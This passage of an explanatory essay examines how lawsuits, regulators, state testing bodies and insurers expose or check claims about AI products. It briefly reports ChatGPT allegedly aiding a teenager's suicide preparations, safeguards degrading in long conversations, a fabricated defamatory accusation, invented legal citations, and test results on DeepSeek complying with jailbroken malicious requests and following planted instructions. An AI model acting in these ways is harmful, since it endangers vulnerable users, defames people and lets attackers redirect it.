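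Lawsuits have made some internal messages public. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". This is evidence of what a senior employee expected the product to do to publishers, which no outside test of the model could have revealed, but it doesn't measure how often the model copies. The publishers say that 10.8 million of their works are at issue. They were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment (a decision without a trial) when Rijo (2026) published *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* in early November.

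### Deaths and self-harm

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot posing as a fictional character and that the company had designed its service to cause such dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with the company and with Google, another defendant, on undisclosed terms. The public had learned what some of the conversations contained, but the case ended before any expert could present tests of the chatbot at trial.

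Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Because they already had his conversations with ChatGPT, much of their evidence was public before discovery began. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him prepare for suicide and that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, blamed his "misuse" of the product.

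On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training might degrade. This mattered to every user of the model. A tester who sent one alarming message and received a helpline number would not have found the problem.

Other families have since sued. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of them, announced three new cases in October, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits by December. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general has relied on Adam Raine's conversations in the state's own suit, so evidence one family published has already helped another party.

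The plaintiffs' lawyers selected the conversations in these complaints. The conversations show what a model can do at its worst, but they can't show how often it behaves that way or whether it caused a death.

### Invented accusations

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's answer included the false claim that the group had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The court record showed that ChatGPT had correctly summarised passages that the journalist pasted in. When he gave it a web link, it first replied that it couldn't open the link, then generated the false accusation.

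The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and he soon established that the story was false. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. The public can learn from the judgment how the error arose, but developers can also learn from it that warnings can protect them.

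The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. In October, he sued Google over other false statements.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a clearer financial stake. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that the AI summaries above its search results had wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers had cancelled contracts as a result. Someone reading that summary might choose another installer and never learn that it was false, but the company had a reason to investigate because it was losing customers.

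Defamation suits reveal errors that AI models make about people and businesses with reputations to protect, but not errors about someone like a medieval king, because no one can sue over those.

### Investors and exaggerated claims

Investor lawsuits come closest to challenging claims about what AI models can do. Upstart, an American lending company, told the market that its AI model judged borrowers better than traditional credit scores did. Its shares lost more than half their value in one day in May 2022, and investors sued. In September 2023 a federal court in Ohio let part of the case proceed, including complaints about specific statements on the model's performance, but dismissed complaints about vaguer praise, which it considered sales talk. In June 2025 Apple shareholders sued, alleging that the company had promised an AI-improved version of its Siri assistant without having a working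 prototype.

American securities law pauses discovery while a judge considers whether to dismiss a case. Investors who sue must therefore gather enough evidence to avoid dismissal without seeing the company's internal documents, often by interviewing former employees. If they succeed, they can obtain test results that the company never published.

Investors' losses depend on the share price, so investors have little reason to challenge a false claim that never affected it. An exaggeration about a model's accuracy can matter a great deal to a hospital while hardly affecting shareholders. Even a successful suit mainly establishes what executives knew when they made a statement.

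Courts generally presume that the investor with the greatest financial interest should lead a securities class action, a suit on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The lawyers' fees usually come out of the money recovered for the class, so smaller investors who receive part of that money also help pay for the suit.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers check their opponents' AI output every day without suing an AI developer. When a brief cites cases that an AI invented, the opposing lawyer has to answer the brief, gains by discrediting it, and can look up a suspicious case in minutes.

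Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on invented material, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. These included 462 from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI.

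Some of the decline may come from delays in recording cases. In early May, Charlotin's total was 1,398, including dozens of decisions from April. Subtracting the later quarters from his November total leaves 1,406 decisions from before April, so he must have added older decisions since early May. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

Tests of the models are also less encouraging. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from about 25 per cent with early versions to 1.2 per cent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 per cent with GPT-5.1. The tests stopped with models from late 2025, so newer models could still explain some of the decline in 2026.

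Even a complete count of court decisions would miss many incidents. In 2025, The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* noted that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear in the legal database Westlaw.

The cases that come to light mostly involve small law firms and people without a lawyer. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90 per cent of the 129 firms and offices involved were lawyers working alone or firms with at most 25 lawyers. Another 160 cases involved people without a lawyer. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributed 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves. Large firms may check more, but neither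 count adjusts for how many filings each group makes.

Nobody seems to have counted who discovers the fake AI citations in court filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their fake citations. Opposing lawyers also found the fakes in two New York cases described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. In Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, Peter Henderson, one of the Princeton researchers who tested ChatGPT's citations, says the adversarial system generally exposes fake cases, though a few probably escape.

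Invented citations can go unnoticed when the opposing lawyer doesn't check them. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog in which one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer missed them and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial court adopted. The opposing lawyer's client tried to raise the error on appeal, but the appeals court held that he had forfeited the right to do so.

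Two lawyers and a judge can each assume that one of the others has checked the citations, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Courts have begun to change the incentives. Some make whoever filed fake citations pay for the hours the other side spent on them. In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court fined the lawyer who filed fake citations $10,000 and refused to award fees to the opposing lawyers, who hadn't noticed them.

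Lawyers check experts' evidence too. In a 2025 copyright suit, lawyers for music publishers found that an Anthropic data scientist had cited an article with the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers explained that the company's model, Claude, had introduced the error while formatting the reference, and the judge struck out the passage.

A lawyer who finds one fake citation helps her client and the court, but other AI users learn little from it. Charlotin collects many such findings in a shared database, which he also uses to promote an automated citation checker he developed. The database is of limited use to someone choosing between models, because only 34 of the 114 cases that Pfefferkorn analysed identified the tool, and a count of failures without a count of successful uses gives no error rate. The cases do show that specialist products can fail in practice. Westlaw's AI tools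 appeared in 6 of the 34 cases and LexisNexis's in 3.

Automated checking could reduce the burden on opponents. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some mistakes that models had made, and had AI agents look for them. The best agent, which used GPT-5, caught 84 per cent of the faulty citations. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55 per cent, implying that only about 41 per cent of its warnings were correct. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error. Ordinary briefs presumably contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

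### What settlements keep secret

Much of the evidence a suit uncovers never becomes public. Judges often issue protective orders, which forbid the parties and their experts to disclose confidential material. The public may see some of it when a party files it with the court in support of a motion, as with the unsealed OpenAI messages. If the parties settle before filing it, the material usually stays private.

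The legal scholar Owen Fiss wrote in *Against Settlement* (1984) that courts should not encourage settlement as a general aim. He argued that a poorer plaintiff may accept too little because she needs money at once or can't afford a trial, and that people who settle for an organisation or group may lack real authority to consent for it. He also held that a court's job is to interpret and enforce public values, and that settlement replaces this with peace between the parties.

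Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that Fiss treated settlement only as a substitute for judgment, whereas people who resolve a dispute themselves can sometimes achieve a deeper justice. Carrie Menkel-Meadow later argued in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995) that a dispute belongs first to the people who have it, and that they can agree on remedies a court would not order. A grieving parent has no obligation to go through years of litigation so that other people can learn how a chatbot works.

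These replies are strongest when a dispute affects only the parties. When many customers use the same model, others may face the same defect, and the developer can pay the company that sues to keep it secret. Suppose a defect costs one company 1 million dollars, and 40 other customers lose 500,000 each without knowing why. If a public judgment would lead all 40 to sue successfully, the developer would save 20 million dollars by keeping the defect secret. It could offer the first company several times its loss to settle quietly, and the company would gain nothing by refusing. A developer will pay more to prevent a judgment when other users would learn more from it.

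Settlements don't have to be secret. The parties can publish their terms, and Florida has long had a law against court orders that conceal public hazards. But if neither side wants publicity, someone else has to ask for it, and outsiders may not know there is anything to ask for.

### Old models and small losses

Discovery concerns what happened before the suit. The 20 million conversations in the copyright case date from between December 2022 and November 2024. Adam Raine used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a trial would be about a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose. Some lessons still apply, since testers can check whether new models also become less safe in long conversations. The prospect of future suits may also make developers more careful, even if no particular suit comes in time to help current users.

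People whose losses are too small to justify suing alone can get to court only through a class action. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a class action by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, or about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 500,000 books. Few authors would have paid for a federal suit over one book to win that amount. Outsiders learned in detail from the case how Anthropic had obtained its training material, but little about how its models behaved.

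Users harmed by a model's bad answers have a harder time suing as a class than writers whose books were pirated. American courts generally require the questions that members of a damages class share to outweigh the questions that differ between them, and each user asked something different, relied on the answer to a different extent and lost a different amount. A class can form more easily around something the developer did to everyone in the same way, such as collecting data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action filed against the company in October, in the same week that eight states sued it.

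Developers can also use contracts to stop users from pooling their claims. OpenAI's terms of use have required most American consumers to take disputes to individual arbitration, a private hearing with limited discovery and usually no published decision. A user who lost 300 dollars to a wrong answer could take the claim to arbitration, but the next user would have to find the fault again.

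## What do regulators test when they act against false claims about AI?

A user who loses $300 to a wrong answer can complain to a regulator for free, because taxpayers fund the regulator. Regulators are an example of Olson's other remedy, paying for the shared good through taxes, and are not members of the group of users in his sense. In the example of the bank and the million small users, the bank stops after three batches of tests, although six are worthwhile. A tax of 60 cents on each small user would pay for all six, and each would save about $5.91.

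The official who spends that tax money saves almost nothing herself. She acts because the law gives her agency a mandate, or official task, which determines what she looks for. Politicians can change the mandate or appoint people who read it differently. The regulators that have acted against AI sellers mostly enforce older laws against misleading customers or investors. They ask whether a claim was true and whether the seller had grounds for making it, and they can often answer without testing the product.

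### The duty to have evidence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. It reasons that a seller who states a fact about a product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the statement, so a seller without one has deceived its customers even if the claim later proves true. Lawyers call this requirement substantiation.

The FTC developed the rule in a 1972 decision about a sunburn treatment made by Pfizer. It reasoned that society pays far less if a manufacturer confirms its own claim than if each customer has to investigate it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a seller whose advertisement refers to particular evidence, such as tests showing 98 per cent accuracy, must have at least that evidence. Otherwise, the amount required depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the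 cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field would consider reasonable.

If a case goes to court, the FTC must still prove that the advertisement made the claim and that the evidence was inadequate. But the seller has to show what evidence it relied on, which saves the regulator a lot of money. Suppose fifty companies advertise AI tools as 98 per cent accurate, and an independent test of each tool costs 100,000 dollars. Testing them all would cost 5 million dollars. If demanding and reading a company's evidence costs 2,000 dollars, the regulator can question all fifty for 100,000 dollars and investigate only those with poor answers.

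Under European consumer law, national authorities can similarly require a trader to supply evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient.

The rule works less well when nobody agrees on what a good test is. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for AI performance claims were still developing, and that it expected sellers to need information about how a model was trained and tested.

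The evidence in the main American cases varies widely.

| Seller | Claim | Evidence against it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98 per cent accurate | Test results published by the model's developers | None |
| DoNotPay, a chatbot for legal help | Works like a human lawyer | The company had not tested this | $193,000 |
| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms | AI targets advertising by listening to conversations | The service resold email lists | $930,000 |
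| Delphia, an investment adviser | AI predicts which companies will succeed | The firm lacked the AI it described | $225,000 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completes over 90 per cent of purchases | People placed the orders by hand, according to prosecutors | Undecided in mid-2026 |
| Pieces Technologies, a maker of software that summarises hospital records | Fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 | Texas officials called the figure "likely inaccurate" | None |

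### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado is the clearest case in which someone had tested the product, but the FTC didn't do the testing. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the model behind the company's detector. They made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it on a public website. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic and other writing and posted the results.

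Workado advertised the model's 98.3 per cent accuracy on academic text. But it sold the detector mainly to people checking marketing copy, and claimed that the detector also worked on text from AI models the students had not used in training. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and the model recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written passages.

The FTC only needed to compare the advertisement with results that were already public. A customer paying $49 a month could have made the same comparison, but only if she knew which model Workado was using.

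The FTC was less careful with the numbers when it announced the case. It gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53 per cent, and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53 per cent was the share of AI-written passages that the model caught. If that figure and the overall accuracy of 74.5 per cent come from one test in which half the passages were AI-written, the model must also have recognised about 96 per cent of the human ones, since the overall accuracy would be the average of the two rates. About 93 per cent of the passages it flagged would then have been AI-written, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Workado's claim was still unsupported, but someone who relied on the announcement would have thought the detector worse than it was.

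Workado settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must have sufficient evidence before making a claim about any AI detector and must post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The posting requirement could help buyers and competitors who never dealt with the FTC, because they can read the description.

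The evidence must also be timely, which matters because a detector tested on last year's models may miss text from this year's. The order requires adequate evidence each time the company makes a claim, so one recent test might support several advertisements, although CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* interpreted the order as requiring new tests whenever the company repeats a claim.

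The advertisements ran from November 2022 to June 2024, and the FTC approved the final order in August 2025. Customers received an email about the settlement but no refund. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

### Claims without tests

The FTC (2025) based its case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", on the company's lack of testing. It alleged that DoNotPay had never checked whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to assess its legal documents and advice. The company had to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a lawyer unless it had evidence.

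In its letters to people who commented on the settlement, the FTC distinguished this unsubstantiated claim from two claims that it alleged were false or misleading. One was that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address. The other was about features that the subscription lacked.

The FTC did not have to establish how often the chatbot gave bad advice. Subscribers learned that the company lacked proof for its claims, but not whether the letters it had drafted for them were sound. The Stanford researchers who checked legal research tools by hand spent far more effort per product, but lawyers could learn from their results how often to expect an error.

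### Products that did not exist

Sometimes the advertised AI does not exist, so there is no accuracy to measure. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. They claimed it used AI to overhear conversations through phones and other devices and target ads to people nearby. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a significant markup.

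A local shop would have struggled to discover this, because it could see only how many customers came in after an advertisement, and that number depends on many other things. An investigator who could trace the lists to their source didn't need to run an experiment. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. The FTC planned to use the money to compensate Cox's customers.

According to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026), the firms had stopped or nearly stopped selling the service by mid-2024, two years before the final orders of August 2026. The orders require the firms to keep, for five years after last making a claim about the covered services, any test or study that contradicts it. The FTC could therefore use the firms' own unfavourable results in a future case. None of the three firms admitted wrongdoing.

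The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects American investors, has brought similar cases. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that neither firm had used AI as claimed, so it did not need to judge the quality of any predictions.

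The case of Nate is more revealing because its investors had a lot to lose. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that Saniger, the founder, raised more than 42 million dollars through false statements about the app's AI, and that he told one investor the app completed more than 90 per cent of purchases automatically.

According to the allegations, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel summarises in *The First Real Test*, the true automation rate was "effectively zero" because contractors in the Philippines and later Romania placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that tracked automation, and gave investors' own orders priority so that they would go through smoothly. If so, an investor who tested the app with a purchase would have seen it succeed without learning whether a person or software had placed the order.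 Investors' large stakes gave them a reason to check, but only someone with the company's records could have found out.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In mid-2026, Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first about AI disclosures heading for trial instead of a settlement. In an earlier case, the former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of a year and a day. The SEC had alleged that the company reported results for its AI fraud detector with "no actual data" behind them.

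The SEC's recent cases involve even cruder deceptions. The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes a trading platform, Cryptoaiml, that advertised AI signals with 98 per cent accuracy but allegedly never made a trade. In another case, the advertised trading bots allegedly did not exist. The article counts no SEC actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, but the count depends on what "focused" means, since in May the SEC (2026) charged a Texas man with raising about 12.3 million dollars, partly by promising to use AI trading bots.

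These cases protect people from fraud but reveal little about widely used models. Regulators may soon look more closely at listed companies that sell real AI, since EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reported in October that the SEC was reviewing what AI companies tell investors.

The payments are also small if the aim is to deter exaggeration. Suppose a false claim earns a seller 200,000 dollars in extra profit and the regulator catches one seller in twenty. The penalty would have to exceed 4 million dollars to make the claim unprofitable on average. The consumer-protection lawyer Anthony DiResta describes one much larger judgment, of 18 million dollars against the Air AI group of companies and their owners, but those allegations centred on promises of income and refunds as well as on what the AI could do.

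### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated the company and announced a settlement in September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product, according to the Attorney General.

Texas officials concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate but published no rate of their own. If the rate refers to errors per summary, a random sample with no severe errors would have to contain about 300,000 summaries to give 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours.

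Disproving a badly inflated claim would take much less work. If the true rate of severe errors were 1 in 1,000, a reviewer who read 3,000 summaries would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the company's figure were right, the chance would be only about 3 per cent. The review would take 250 hours, which a large hospital or a state government could manage. Substantiation requires the seller to do the harder task of showing that the claim is true.

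However, both sides would first have to agree on what counts as severe, because a seller can make almost any error rate look small by counting only the worst errors. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had reported its rate accurately under an independently developed classification of errors, and that no industry-wide classification existed for such summaries.

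Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement required Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them. Pieces also had to tell customers about the product's known limitations. If a hospital knows how a metric is defined, it can compare the claim with its own records, even though the state never told it the true rate.

Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the National Law Review notes that the agreement included none. The agreement lasts five years, and the company can ask to end it after one.

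In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began to investigate whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, told users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent answers. The authority closed the case without a fine after DeepSeek promised to make its warnings clearer and easier to find.

The authority didn't need to measure how often DeepSeek's chatbot invented answers, because all such models sometimes do. A general warning is easy to require and reaches every user. But users can't tell from it whether to expect 2 or 20 invented answers in every 100. Warnings also helped OpenAI avoid liability in Mark Walters's defamation suit.

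### When the mandate changes

A regulator's priorities can change after an election, while a bank's reason to test its AI changes with its potential losses. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, so that none would "unduly burden AI innovation", and to reconsider the agency's existing orders.

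In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The order had barred Rytr from offering a service that generates customer reviews, because users could ask it for fake ones. As DiResta recounts, the FTC concluded that the original complaint had described no violation of the law, because it had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote deceptive advertising or knew that its users would break the law.

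The original case against Rytr concerned what users might do with the tool rather than exaggerated claims about it. The FTC still acts against unsubstantiated claims. It finalised the Workado order a month after the *AI Action Plan* appeared and pursued Cox the following year. Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025, many of them over claims made to other businesses. At the time of the Cox orders, only two of the agency's five seats were filled, so two commissioners decided which cases to bring.

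On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It reasoned that customers expect an AI to aim for truthful answers, so a developer may deceive them if it secretly designs the AI to put some other goal first. Under the proposal, a developer could break the law by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are, or by failing to disclose clearly that its system pursues goals users wouldn't expect, but wrong answers alone would not be a violation.

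Misrepresenting an error rate is an ordinary false claim, and a test can expose it. Secret steering is harder to prove, and the payments news site PYMNTS pointed out that the FTC has no test to distinguish it from honest error. Suppose a model is wrong on 3 per cent of factual questions in general but on 12 per cent of those where the truth would embarrass its developer. The developer may have steered it, or the training data may have contained too many of the company's press releases. Testers would see the same answers either way. The regulator would need the developer's instructions and internal messages to learn the cause, and it can demand these in an investigation.

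Keith Fentonmiller objected to the proposal on free-speech grounds in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026). He argued that the US Constitution protects the choices behind a chatbot's answers as a form of editing, and that the proposal identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer. He recalled that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have meant judging the content of the news.

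Fentonmiller's argument is strong where people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. It is much weaker for a claim such as "98 per cent accurate", and he approved of the action against DoNotPay. The FTC took comments until 31 July, and by early September it had not said when it would decide.

That month the FTC also confirmed an inquiry into AI developers. Its AI cases had mostly involved sellers of particular products, whose false claims affected their own customers. A false claim about a model that many companies build on can mislead all of them. The FTC can compel developers to hand over internal test results, which customers and rivals cannot do. But it generally has to keep such material confidential during an investigation, so other users benefit only if it brings a case, publishes a report or persuades the developer to change something.

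### State testing bodies

Some governments also pay specialists to test models directly. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States created a similar body within its Commerce Department and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The two bodies mainly test whether the most advanced models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether models might act dangerously on their own, and how easily users can defeat the models' safeguards. Neither was set up to verify advertisements. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published reports on both.

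These tests depended on the developers' consent. The American body had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and no British law requires a developer to let the institute test an unreleased model. A developer can therefore refuse, offer less access or leave too little time. The testers also have a reason to be lenient, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other. They share some findings only with the developer, which may fix a fault without users learning about it.

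Consent matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of several such models from DeepSeek. It reported that, under a common technique for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. AI agents running on the same DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were handling.

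Companies that were considering DeepSeek could use these results without paying for them. But the centre had an interest in the comparison. The Commerce Department's instructions for the renamed centre included assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. That interest may explain why the centre tested these models first. It doesn't make the measurements wrong, and others can repeat them because the models are public.

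In 2024 the British institute also released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. A company that uses it avoids the cost of writing its own, but still has to choose test questions that suit its work.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act makes testing less dependent on consent. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, but suppliers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

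The Commission can demand a developer's documents, including records of how it tested a model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious dangers that could spread widely because the model is very capable or heavily used. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such risks.

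For these evaluations, the Commission can require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

These powers could overcome the refusals and delays that a voluntary tester has to accept. But to use them, the Commission needs enough skilled staff and must be willing to confront large foreign companies, whose governments may object. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so it may learn more about a model than it can tell users.

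The Commission enforces the Act's duties but is not responsible for confirming every score a developer advertises. A law firm that doubted a developer's claim about a bar exam could complain to a national consumer authority if the claim had misled consumers. If only businesses had relied on the claim, the firm might have to use its country's rules on misleading business advertising or test the model itself.

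## Why did insurers pay for testing laboratories, and are they doing so for AI?

A law firm that can't get a regulator to check a developer's claim can still buy insurance against losses from the AI's mistakes. The insurer then has its own reason to check the claim.

An insurer that covers many people has a large stake in preventing losses that are small for each of them. In the earlier example, 20,000 users each lose 300 dollars to a preventable error. An insurer that covered all of them would face 6 million dollars in claims, so it would gain even if it paid the full 1 million dollars that prevention costs.

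In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments because they are better at collecting the necessary information. In an article for the Cato Institute, they explained that insurers have a reason to do so because, once a policyholder has paid the premium, the insurer gains most from preventing an accident. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can also require it and attract customers with a lower premium.

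But insurance also makes people less careful, an effect known as moral hazard. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples buys a policy that pays 90 per cent of its losses from AI errors. The tests that cost 100,000 dollars and avert 500,000 of losses would then save the bank only 50,000, so it stops testing. The million small users now depend on the insurer, which would save 450,000 dollars in claims by paying for the tests but may not know that they are needed. Trout (2025) holds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages. Those efforts include leaving policyholders to pay part of each loss, charging more for riskier behaviour and refusing claims from those who break the policy's terms.

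Competition between insurers is another obstacle. If ten insurers each cover a tenth of the 20,000 users, the precaution saves each of them 600,000 dollars, so none will pay 1 million dollars for it alone. An insurer that inspects a policyholder's own equipment doesn't have this problem, because it keeps most of the savings until the policy comes up for renewal. Insurers have therefore had to work together to pay for tests that help everyone.

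### Boiler inspection

Steam boilers in nineteenth-century factories sometimes exploded. After an explosion in 1854, English boiler users formed an association in Manchester that inspected boilers but paid no compensation. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, was the first American company to sell inspection and insurance together. According to Munich Re, the insurer that now owns it, the founders saw insurance as an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good.

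By 1916 insurers were spending about half of their boiler insurance premiums on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 as dangerous. Fitch told other insurance specialists that inspection lowered claims paid relative to premiums, and warned that a company that saved on inspectors would lose more on explosions. The number of defects doesn't show how many explosions the inspectors prevented, since some of these boilers would have lasted for years anyway.

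When the insurer Hartford inspected a factory's boiler, it protected the workers and neighbours, who paid nothing. Owners of other boilers benefited only from its records. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) printed Hartford's count of 170 American boiler explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. Sawmills and woodworking shops had the most, with 47, so a sawmill owner with no policy could learn that his trade was dangerous.

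Hartford also helped write the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. More than 100 countries now use the code, according to Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014), so it protects people who have never heard of the company. Governments also came to rely on insurers' inspectors. The Maine Legislature's *Legislative Document No. 719*, a 1957 bill, provided for them to inspect the boilers their companies insured, at no cost to the state.

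But railway locomotives were mostly uninsured and often exploded. Fitch reported that these explosions became less frequent after a federal commission took control of how companies designed, built and inspected locomotive boilers.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago because its builders had run miles of untried electrical wiring through flammable buildings. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016) recounts that the insurers brought in a young electrical engineer, William Merrill, and wrote the policies partly because of his inspections. In 1894 he opened a testing laboratory there with money from fire insurers and some manufacturers. In 1895 he and his small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. A national board of fire insurers had begun to contribute, so no single company had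 to pay for tests that helped its competitors.

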